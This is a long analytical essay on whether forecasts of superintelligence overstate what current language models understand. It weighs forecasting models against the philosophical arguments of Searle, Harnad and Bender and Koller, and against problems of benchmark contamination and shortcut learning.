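# Do superintelligence forecasts overestimate what current AI understands?

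## What is forecast and what sceptics say is overestimated

Superintelligence means an AI system far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Nobody has announced one. Several forecasting groups and the heads of some AI companies expect one within a few years, and most of them base this on extrapolating from what current systems can do. Sceptics reply that forecasters see high test scores and fluent writing and infer more understanding than current systems have.

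The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has tried to quantify "far more capable". *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines a superintelligent system as one whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. For example, a system that outperformed every mathematician but could not plan a warehouse would not qualify.

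Forecasts of the date vary, though less than the heated debate suggests. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), hosted by Patel, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave a chance above 50% that AI more competent than any human expert will arrive before 2029, while the researcher Ege Erdil gave about 20%.

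### How a language model is made

The dispute is about large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An LLM is a neural network, a program that passes its input through many layers of arithmetic. Its settings, called parameters, come from training rather than from a programmer. OpenAI's GPT-3, an early LLM, had about 175 billion of them.

Training starts with text prediction. The model receives a passage with the last word missing and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives an example in *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an essay for The Yale Review. After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", the word *deserved* should get a high probability and *grapes* a very low one. A second program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual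 next word more likely. Developers repeat this over as many web pages, books and video transcripts as they can find.

The resulting model continues text well but makes a poor assistant, so human feedback comes next. Workers pick the best of several responses to the same request, and the developer trains the model towards what they prefer.

The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a person or program can check. The model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Mathematics and programming suit this best because proof checkers and software tests can verify results quickly. Companies now apply the method to office work too. The blog post *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes how a data company might hire an expert in cross-border buyouts to build a mock workplace with documents, spreadsheets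 and criteria for success. AI labs buy thousands of such environments. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, improvements increasingly come from refinement after the initial training on text. An objection that applies only to text prediction therefore covers less of a 2026 model's training than it did of GPT-3's.

### How forecasters get a date

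A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule that developers use to compare systems. Forecasters usually plot scores of this sort against time and extend the line to some level that matters.

The AI Futures Project used the time horizon as its measure. This is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a set success rate. The evaluation organisation METR publishes it for software tasks. The forecasters extend the trend until it reaches an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff, but they have to guess how long a horizon that requires. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one because a single new model had impressed him.

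The second ingredient is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Davidson and Houlden describe this loop in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Better AI supplies more research labour, which speeds up progress in software, which in turn makes AI better. They hold computing power constant in their model to see how far the loop could run on software alone.

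Such a loop can also die out, because each advance uses up some of the easier ideas and the next one takes more effort. In the AI Futures Project's model, the outcome depends largely on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. If taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before. If not, further progress depends on more computing power. The group's simulations produce both outcomes, including some in which a fully automated researcher leads to superintelligence within months. The group says that only some of its parameter values are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses.

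A small worked case from Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shows how the extrapolation goes. They start from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo's estimates are:

- uplift in August 2026: 2x
- time for (uplift − 1) to double: 5 months
- uplift at which an automated coder has arrived: 20x

So (uplift − 1) has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, they take 21 months and end in May 2028. This date is less sensitive to the starting value than to the doubling time. A METR study of developers found an uplift between 1.04x and 1.2x, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting at 1.2x moves the date to May 2029, while a doubling time of ten months instead of five moves the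 original date to early 2030. All of these dates assume that the curve keeps its shape.

More detailed models can be more sensitive to individual parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one parameter in the AI Futures Model, which sets whether the time-horizon trend curves upwards, can move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model.

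Forecasts moved sharply in November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called this the biggest single reason they now think AI that makes human AI researchers redundant will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

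### The sceptical argument in four premises

Sceptics seldom write their case out as a formal argument. Put that way, it runs:

1. The forecasts rest on measured performance.
2. That performance overstates what the systems understand.
3. The missing understanding is needed for superintelligence.
4. It will not arrive on the forecast schedule.

Conclusion: the forecasts are too early or too confident.

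A sceptic who holds that the missing understanding *will not* arrive in time is also making a forecast and needs evidence for it. If the sceptic holds only that nobody has good reason to expect it in time, the most they can conclude is that the forecasts are overconfident. How well that criticism applies depends on the forecaster. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% range for the automated coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030. Eli Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070, which is difficult to call overconfident.

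O'Shaughnessy (2023) made this argument before the current forecasts appeared. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, he argued that the urgency around superintelligence came from extrapolating a recent trend, and that the phrase "artificial intelligence" makes it easy to see striking performance on some tasks as a prelude to general intelligence. He also expected shortages of data and money to slow the trend, a separate objection that doesn't concern understanding.

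Mitchell's essay of June 2026 is the main recent statement of the sceptics' case. She acknowledges AI's achievements, including gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and contributions to biology and weather prediction, but argues that its ability is "jagged". The systems do very well at some tasks and fail at others that people find similar or easier. Their skill at one task does not predict skill at related tasks the way it usually does in people.

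She then gives several reasons why benchmark scores overstate the systems' abilities. Test items may have leaked into the training data. An accuracy score does not show whether a system would still answer correctly if the question were reworded. Right answers can also come from the wrong cue. A network described in 2018 classified skin lesions accurately, but was more likely to label a lesion malignant when the photograph contained a ruler, because malignant lesions in its training pictures often had one beside them. And exams written for people are designed for candidates who have not memorised a large part of the internet.

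Part of her explanation is that LLMs learn differently from people, who seek out information, act on the world through a body and care about what happens to them. A text predictor does none of this. She concludes from LLMs' odd errors that any "world models" they have (internal representations of how some part of the world is arranged and changes) are not like ours.

Mitchell criticises predictions by company heads, such as the suggestion by Anthropic's Dario Amodei in January 2026 that models might be 6 to 12 months from doing everything software engineers do. She argues that these predictions rest on benchmarks, which have a poor record of predicting success outside the test. She also argues that they treat a job as a collection of tasks, when most jobs require someone to see how the tasks fit together and to adapt as things change.

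This is a direct case for premises 1 and 2. For premise 3 she argues only about jobs, and superintelligence could conceivably arrive without AI first doing ordinary jobs well. She gives the least support for premise 4, where she cites OpenAI's cofounder Ilya Sutskever, who said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem fundamental, and recalls some famous predictions that failed. Her essay is therefore a better argument for "too confident" than for "too early".

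### Where the argument can break

The argument depends on all four premises. If any one of them is false, the conclusion might still be true for some other reason, but this argument would not have shown it.

On premise 1, some forecasts never used test scores. The AI Futures Project lists several other methods, including expert surveys, comparisons with the brain's computing power, and revenue extrapolation. The leading AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year in late 2025, and their revenue was growing about fourfold annually. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group itself considers this extrapolation somewhat silly, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off. But revenue comes from customers paying for work, so a gap between test scores and understanding would not undermine it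 as evidence in the same way. By August, Lifland and colleagues had added revenue and coding uplift to their time-horizon method and found that all three gave similar dates for the automated coder.

That would weaken premise 1 considerably, but the November revision relied heavily on METR's assessment of Anthropic. The twofold acceleration is a benchmark result. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, that it drops to 1.4x once models from other labs are included, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff had found most informative. Premise 1 therefore holds for the most aggressive current forecasts, but less well for the broader family of forecasts. Testing it requires looking at how each forecast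 is built and at what AI does in real work.

Most of the research has focused on premise 2. Sutskever worries about generalisation but rejects the premise's strongest form. He argued in 2023 that a network which learns to predict text accurately is learning a model of the world that produced the text. Four kinds of evidence bear on the premise: theoretical arguments about what text can teach, the validity of benchmarks, experiments that alter familiar problems, and studies of the models' internal workings.

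Patel's reply is the most awkward for sceptics because he accepts premise 2 and disputes premise 3. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he agrees that current models are worse than humans at almost everything, saying that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". But he argues that AI research, like mathematics, has quick checks, such as the loss on held-out text, which measures how badly a model predicts writing it has never seen. A system with narrow skill at this kind of research could find better learning methods, and such methods tend to work widely. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, for translation, and later found it was also good at generating images. On this view, a system could build a superintelligence without having the broad understanding that the superintelligence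 itself would need.

Cindy Wu, a critic of Patel, objected that somebody first has to define the metric, and that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a number that a system can raise without cheating. Patel answers that held-out loss is already such a number, and that most past improvement in training data came from better filtering and synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in any other field. This answers the objection for the text-prediction stage, but less clearly for abilities such as judgement, for which no agreed number exists. The most relevant evidence is what AI has achieved on open research problems and inside the labs.

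A person can also accept the first three premises and still expect the gap to close in time. Kokotajlo says he has been unimpressed by talk of limits, because the past decade brought "one vaunted limitation after another being overcome". He does consider limits plausible in two areas, learning continuously while in use and learning from little data. Premise 4 depends on how fast old failures have disappeared and on whether optimists or sceptics have forecast more accurately.

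Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, quotes the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi as calling forecasts of smarter-than-human AI by 2030 baseless. Her reason is that nobody can specify the operations a machine would carry out to build a machine smarter than us. Häggström replies that this argument would count against forecasting almost any invention before someone knows how to make it. The argument also fits the history of LLMs badly, because developers never specified the operations by which a model writes a working program, and models acquired them through training anyway.

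### Three claims that pass for one

People who call themselves AI sceptics may hold any of three positions, and the four premises require only one of them.

The most sweeping sceptical claim is that LLMs understand nothing. Critics of early models called them "stochastic parrots" and "autocomplete on steroids", and the idea is still around. *The left is missing out on AI* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) quotes the magazine *n+1* as saying that the industry's "foremost feat of marketing has been the term *intelligence* itself", and criticises the left for refusing to engage seriously with the technology. If the claim were true, premise 2 would be secure, but the claim has become hard to defend. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) calls perhaps the most important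 advance in mathematics in a century. Anyone who says that Claude understood nothing during that work must be using "understanding" to mean something other than being able to do things.

Mitchell claims that LLMs understand unevenly, which is what premise 2 requires. That claim is compatible with spectacular successes. According to heise online, the International AI Safety Report describes the same pattern, with models that excel in complex settings but fail at counting objects.

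The third position is that AI may be very capable and still change the world slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where "normal" includes technologies as important as electricity and the internet. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than progress in capabilities will. Someone can hold this position and still believe that LLMs understand a great deal, because the dispute is mostly about what happens after capable AI arrives rather than when it arrives.

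One of Mitchell's examples shows how easily the second and third positions are confused. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that neural networks would outperform radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training radiologists. Ten years later, she notes, AI has replaced none of them and there is a shortage. The systems may have been unable to do the whole job, or they may have been able to do much of it while hospitals, insurers and the law were slow to adapt. The shortage is consistent with both explanations, so by itself it is weak evidence of what the systems understand.

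### Two senses of "understanding"

The word "understand" also needs defining. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026, in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*) separates two main accounts. On an *ability-based* account, understanding something means being able to explain, apply and transfer it reliably, including in unfamiliar cases. On a *model-based* account, it means having an internal representation that mirrors the thing's structure and using that representation to reason.

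A system can appear to understand something when judged by its predictions but not when judged by its internal model. Chen and colleagues cite a system that other researchers trained on taxi routes. It predicted routes well, but when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by its predictions, the map contained streets that could not exist.

However, an ability-based account does not have to rely on test scores alone. The same paper describes two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up past measurements in a table and gets 83% of a test right. The other computes the distance from Newton's laws, ignoring air resistance, and gets 76%. Judged only by score, the table counts as understanding falling better, but it has no answer for a time it doesn't contain, while the equation still works. If ability includes handling new cases, both accounts favour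 the equation. Mitchell's complaints about leaked test items and reworded questions are similar, because she argues that benchmarks fail to distinguish programs like the table from programs like the equation.

Chen and colleagues treat her remarks about bodies and caring as optional extra requirements, one about how a system acquired its abilities and the other about whether it has experiences. A sceptic may insist on either. Forecasters can reply that they are predicting what AI will be able to do, and that a system that outperformed every expert would confirm the forecast whether or not it felt anything.

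The same reply also challenges premises 2 and 3, which must use "understanding" in the same sense. Suppose a sceptic defends premise 2 by pointing to distorted internal models, like the taxi system's map, and premise 3 by saying that a superintelligence must cope with unfamiliar situations. Both claims may be true, but the first concerns what is inside the system and the second what it can do, so they do not combine into an argument. The sceptic can repair this in two ways. One is to use "understanding" to mean abilities in both premises and show that current systems fail to transfer what they have learned. Premise 3 is then close to true by definition, at least for the finished superintelligence, and the argument depends mostly on premise 4. The other is to use "understanding" to mean accurate internal models in both premises and show that a system with a distorted one cannot reach superhuman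 ability, however much training it gets.

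## Theoretical arguments over whether training on text can produce understanding

Some sceptics think they can show without experiments that a computer program, or a system trained only on text, cannot understand anything, however well it performs. If one of their arguments is sound, performance overstates understanding in current models and in every future model of the same kind. But only some of the arguments also predict that the system will fail at a task, and only those could count against a forecast of superintelligence.

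### The Chinese Room

In the 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, such a program could answer that he had not eaten it, although the story did not say so. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher Searle (1980) denied that the program understood the story.

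He imagines himself locked in a room with piles of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to pass out in reply to the ones that come in, going only by their shapes. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. As an argument:

1. A program works on symbols by their shape alone.
2. A person could carry out any such program by hand without understanding the symbols.
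3. A computer running the program has nothing relevant that the person lacks.

Conclusion: running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding.

According to the systems reply, the best-known answer to Searle's Chinese room argument, the man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responds that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

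Searle's response assumes that nothing inside a person can understand something that the person does not, which isn't obvious. Part of everyone's brain works out where a sound is coming from by comparing when it reaches each ear, and most people have no idea that this happens. The memorised rules might similarly produce understanding that the person lacks. But Searle is right that the systems reply gives no reason to think the system understands apart from its good answers, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough. The systems reply therefore shows a gap in his argument but doesn't prove him wrong.

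The thought experiment also makes the man's job sound much easier than it would be. GPT-3 does roughly two arithmetic operations for each of its 175 billion parameters to produce one word. At one operation a second, the man would need about 11,000 years per word. This is a reason to distrust an intuition that comes from picturing a man with a rulebook, though it doesn't refute Searle, whose point is about what is possible in principle.

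Searle assumes that the machine gives perfect answers. This matters for forecasting because, even if he is right, a computer could still do everything a Chinese speaker can do in writing.

### Symbols defined by other symbols

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Harnad (1990) compares a symbol-processing program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads to more Chinese words. A person who already speaks another language might manage it by using their knowledge of what people tend to write about, as cryptologists do when they decipher ancient scripts, but someone with no first language could never start. Harnad concludes that at least some symbols must connect to something other than symbols.

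Harnad proposed that words are connected to what they mean through the senses. A child sees many horses, learns which visual features separate them from mules and donkeys, and attaches the word "horse" to that category. Once enough basic words are grounded this way, the child can learn others from descriptions. For example, a child who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a sentence. Harnad thought neural networks were a natural candidate for learning the features. He was criticising the rule-based AI of his day, and his argument applies to LLMs only because their original training data consisted of text.

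One reply is that meaning may not need this kind of connection. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes Piantadosi and Hill's 2022 proposal that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Nobody has perceived justice, a prime number or a quark. People learn such words mostly from how they relate to other words, and text is full of those relations. A second reply is that an LLM might inherit reference, the link between a word and the thing it refers to, from the community whose writing it was trained on. People can talk about the mathematician Peano without having met him because they belong to a community that has long used his name.

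The first reply works well for abstract concepts. It is also supported by how much more structure text contains than a dictionary does, enough for text-only models to arrange colour words much as people perceive colours. The reply works less well for "horse". A text-only model could know that horses are larger than donkeys and that mules are a cross between the two, yet be unable to pick out the horse in a photograph. Harnad therefore identified something that text leaves out, but it may be a specific, repairable gap rather than a complete absence of meaning.

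Van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-technology researchers surveyed agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### The octopus and the parrot

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied this line of thought to language models. ("NLU" stands for natural language understanding.) They define *form* as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. *Meaning* is a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is something a speaker can use it to communicate. To understand an expression is to recover i from e. Their argument is then:

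1. Meaning connects expressions to something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only expressions.
3. Expressions alone do not carry enough information to recover the connection.

Conclusion: a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

They support the third premise with a story about two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who chat through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, and eventually cuts the line and impersonates one of them. The octopus manages small talk, but when the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can only reply with something like "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it can't give a useful answer.

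In a second thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, but with no data on what any program does when it runs. They argue that the model could not work out a program's output.

Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". When they asked GPT-2 for help fending off a bear in December 2019, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and can usually work out what a short program will print.

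This gives some reason to doubt the third premise, but it doesn't refute the argument, because current models have trained on more than form. Bender and Koller give another reason when they concede that real Java code contains unit tests, which state what a program should return for a given input, and that a learner able to interpret these could conceivably learn what Java means. They add that a human developer would have to build in that ability. Ordinary prose is also full of such records, describing what people did about bears, what happened next and which weapons broke. The octopus had read only two people's small talk, so its silence about the bear might reflect a lack of relevant text rather than a limit on what text in general can teach.

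"Climbing towards NLU" imagines an octopus that learns language only by intercepting people's messages, and argues that more messages would not teach it meaning. People always have new things to say, so the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many responses. This argument assumes that a system without meaning can only memorise. A system that generalises from its examples could answer new questions too, and researchers have since tested this with invented languages that no model could have memorised.

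They also discuss systems that learn to translate between two languages without seeing any translated sentences. If these became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, they say, it would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation doesn't require understanding. A sceptic can say the same about any task a system succeeds at, but each time, that leaves one fewer task that a system without understanding is supposed to fail.

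The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors, who described LLMs as stitching together bits of language by probability, without reference to meaning. The paper was mostly about the drawbacks of ever-larger models and unexamined training data. Their reason for the remark about meaning, as quoted by the philosopher and computer scientist Rapaport in *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026), was that "the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener". Rapaport points out that training that did include a listener could therefore supply what was missing. Training on human feedback is at least a crude version of that.

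The psychologist Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, argues that calling these models parrots insults the intelligence of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, who can surely tell competent language from mimicry. That argument is weak, because people are easily fooled about this. His stronger argument is that knowing a language means being able to use it, as his five-year-old does without being able to diagram a sentence. Bender and Koller would reply that using language includes intending to communicate something. The dispute is then partly about whether the word "understanding" should require that intention.

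### What good prediction requires

Ilya Sutskever starts from the same training method and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that people write about the world, so patterns in text come from patterns in the world and in people's minds. A model can predict the easy words from grammar and common phrases, but to keep improving it has to capture what the text is about. His example is a detective novel that ends with the detective about to name the murderer. To predict the name, the model has to follow the plot.

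The mathematics partly supports him. A model's average loss on text is

L = H(p) + D(p‖q)

where p stands for the true probabilities of the next word and q for the model's. H(p) is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. D(p‖q) measures the gap between the two sets of probabilities, and it is zero only when they agree everywhere. A perfect predictor would therefore get the murderer right as often as the clues allow.

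No model is perfect, though, and the loss is an average, so rare passages hardly affect it. Suppose that one kind of reasoning determines the next word only once in ten million words, and that the model gives the right word a probability of 1% when it should be certain. The loss on that word is about 4.6, but the average over all words rises by less than 0.000001, so training would do little to correct the error. A model can also lower its loss through shortcuts, as the taxi-route system did with its impossible street map.

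Sutskever gives a good reason to expect text prediction to produce *some* understanding of what the text describes, mostly where people have written about it often and in varied ways. He doesn't show that a model will understand every subject. This roughly matches the uneven pattern Mitchell describes, which fits neither the claim that LLMs understand nothing nor the claim that better prediction must eventually produce understanding in every case.

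### Knowledge that people never write down

In *AI and the limits of language* (2022), Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that a system trained on words alone will never reach a human level of understanding. According to The Decoder's summary, they argue that language holds only a small part of human knowledge, and that much of the rest, like the knowledge animals have, is neither verbal nor symbolic. A system that learns only from language would therefore miss most of what people know, "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe".

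Browning and LeCun's claim that people have knowledge they don't write down is plausible, since nobody learns to ride a bicycle from a manual. But this doesn't show that a model can't get that knowledge from text, because a predictor can pick up regularities that no author stated. The forecasts also concern cognitive tasks, so a system that designed better bicycles than any engineer would count towards superintelligence even if it could never ride one. Browning and LeCun would have to show that cognitive work also requires the unwritten knowledge. Some of it probably does, such as planning how a crew will move through a building site.

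A stronger claim, the embodiment argument, is that understanding needs a body, drives and active exploration. Bender and Koller cite some of the best evidence for a version of it. Babies learning English can pick up Mandarin speech sounds from brief sessions with a live speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. Toddlers learn a new word from someone who is looking at the same object as they are, but not from a voice behind a screen. Bender and Koller conclude that children do not learn meaning from form alone and that "we should not expect machines to do so either".

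These studies concern children, however, and LLMs have learned fluent grammar in dozens of languages from the kind of passive exposure that fails with toddlers. They needed vastly more of it, and van Duijn and colleagues suggest that this scale compensates for the lack of social interaction. Needing so much data is a disadvantage where data are scarce, and it affects how soon AI could learn jobs that leave few records, but it doesn't show that a body is necessary.

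Drives are harder to assess. Rapaport lists initiative, intentions and learning from experience among the things LLMs lack, but presents the list as research goals and expects parts of it to become outdated soon. A model with no wishes of its own may still pursue a goal a user gives it.

### What changes when training goes beyond text

Most of these arguments include a premise about models trained only on text. Current models also learn through reinforcement learning, from captioned images, and from programs they run.

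Training on images and running code affect Bender and Koller's argument most, because they said explicitly that it doesn't cover systems whose data connect language to something else. One of their examples was a model that has seen plenty of text and photographs but never a link between the two, and so can't say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Training on images paired with text supplies that link, and running code supplies the inputs and outputs missing from their Java example. Harnad's argument weakens for similar reasons, since a model that can find the horse in a photograph has some of the grounding he asked for.

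Van Duijn and colleagues think tool use weakens the octopus argument too. An agent that deletes a file and then can't open it gets feedback from the world on its use of the word "delete". They add that this feedback arrives mostly as text in the model's working memory, and changes its parameters only if developers later train on the record. The model also can't be physically hurt by its mistakes. They know of no test of whether using tools changes what a model represents.

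LeCun has kept his conclusion even though his original premise no longer describes the leading systems. *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (Brown University, 2026) reports that he said in an April 2026 lecture that systems that manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart". He wants a different design because he thinks models built to predict the next word cannot form proper world models. This claim is about architecture rather than data, so it needs separate evidence.

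Searle's argument also applies to machines with sensors. In 1980 he considered a robot with a camera and arms, and replied that the camera would only send more symbols to the man in the room, who wouldn't know that some of his answers were moving the robot's legs. Sceptics therefore disagree about whether sensory contact would help. Harnad thinks symbols need it to have meaning, while Searle thinks it adds no understanding if the machine is still only running a program.

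### Two misconceptions, and the opposite mistake

*Understanding Large Language Models*, a review chapter by Keller and Eisenmann (July 2026), argues that many dismissals of LLM understanding rest on two misconceptions.

The first argument is that a simple training objective can only produce simple processing. They reply that evolution selects for survival and reproduction, yet it produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. They also cite a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model internally went from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

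This argument answers people whose only objection is that a model just predicts the next word. It doesn't answer Bender and Koller, who object to what the training data leave out rather than to the simplicity of the objective. The comparison with evolution even slightly supports their view, because animals evolved in contact with the world. The Dallas example is better evidence, although it covers only one short chain of reasoning.

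The other misconception is that a system either has a mental ability at the human level or lacks it altogether, so that an LLM's failure on any task people pass would show that it lacks the ability. Keller and Eisenmann answer that such abilities come in degrees and vary among people too. They are right that a few failures don't show a complete lack of understanding. However, Searle had already addressed degrees of understanding in 1980. He said that he understood English well, French less well, German less still and Chinese not at all, and that a computer's understanding "is not just … partial or incomplete; it is zero". Showing that understanding comes in degrees doesn't establish how much, if any, an LLM has. Keller and Eisenmann conclude only that it is premature to dismiss the possibility of LLM understanding.

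Because understanding comes in degrees, there are also limits to what optimists can infer from a model's success. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Lin (2026) treats "LLMs understand nothing" and "LLMs think like humans" as opposite mistakes. People who make the first mistake consider only how the model was trained and ignore what the finished system can do. For example, a model connected to genetics databases scored 0.83 on a genetics benchmark where models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. People who make the second mistake hear fluent, first-person answers and infer beliefs, feelings or a humanlike mind. Lin recommends describing which tasks a system performs reliably and treating agency as a separate matter.

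Rapaport gives an example from ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a therapist by matching patterns and recycling the user's words. When a user pretending to be Hamlet talked to it, ELIZA repeated one of his earlier remarks at a moment when it happened to fit. He exclaimed, "How interesting! I never thought of that!", although the insight was his own. A forecaster who relies on how intelligent a conversation feels can also mistake the user's insight for the program's.

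### Why a chess engine matters

If one of the sceptical arguments succeeds completely, and current AI has no meaning, experience or understanding, does it follow that AI cannot outperform people?

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second and scoring them with a formula. By Searle's standard, Deep Blue, like his adding machine, understood nothing. A system's lack of understanding therefore does not imply that it can't outperform humans. To draw that conclusion, a sceptic needs the further premise that no system can outperform humans at the tasks in question without the kind of understanding that is missing.

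That premise is false for chess. A sceptic can fairly object that chess is unusual, since it has fixed rules, nothing is hidden and a program can always tell who won. Lin makes a related point about AlphaGo, which found strong moves that human players had hardly explored. This kind of search works best when a program can score the results, and less well when people disagree about what counts as good. Moreover, a chess engine only plays chess. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, says that people group chess programs, protein predictors and chatbots under one name and then imagine a single thing that learns flexibly. The chess engine therefore disproves the general inference, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence could lack understanding.

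Superintelligence would have to outperform people at virtually every cognitive task, so a sceptic needs to show that there is a substantial group of tasks that training on text can't teach. If understanding simply means ability, only failures at actual tasks can show that it is missing, not thought experiments about rooms and dictionaries. Searle can't name any such failures, because he grants the machine perfect answers. Bender and Koller did name some, but current models can now do several of those tasks. To use their argument against today's forecasts, a sceptic has to find tasks that models still fail and explain why more training of the current kind won't fix those failures.

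## What benchmark scores show about understanding

Suppose a model gets 90% on a physics test. Someone who concludes that it understands physics is assuming that the questions are a fair sample of physics problems, that the model answered them by doing physics rather than by a method that works only on this test, and that problems which fit on a test resemble the ones that matter elsewhere. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which cannot be observed directly, and AI researchers have borrowed it because "reasoning" and "understanding" cannot be observed directly either.

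### Leaked questions

Data contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Suppose a model can really solve 60% of problems of some type, 30% of the test items have leaked, and it gets 95% of the leaked items right. Its score is then

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 95% = 70.5%

which overstates its skill by 10.5 percentage points. If 60% of the items have leaked by the following year and the model's successor is no more skilled, the score rises to 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 95% = 81%. A forecaster who plots the two scores sees progress where there was none.

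One way to detect whether test questions leaked into a model's training data is to compare its scores on questions written before and after the data's cutoff date. *How do we know how smart AI systems are?* (Mitchell, 2023) describes critics who did this for OpenAI's GPT-4 and found that it solved coding problems published before its 2021 cutoff much better than later ones. OpenAI had searched the training data for test questions, but its method could miss similar passages that weren't identical.

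Leaks also affected GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic word problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports that models did significantly worse on newly written questions of the same kind. It also explains that even without a leak, when researchers spend years choosing whichever methods raise the score on one test, the methods gradually come to fit that test.

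### Right answers from the wrong ability

The skin-lesion classifier that relied on rulers is an example of shortcut learning, in which a system uses a cue that happens to accompany the right answer. Testing it on held-back photographs from the same set would not have exposed the shortcut, because those photographs contained rulers too. Mitchell gives a similar example from language. On one reasoning test, answer options containing the word "not" were more likely to be correct, and a system that relied on such keywords matched human scores.

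Sometimes a test measures something other than what its name suggests. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The correct answer is "not answerable". A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might one that reasons badly. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ranked 53 models on dozens of tests and found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other tests of bias.

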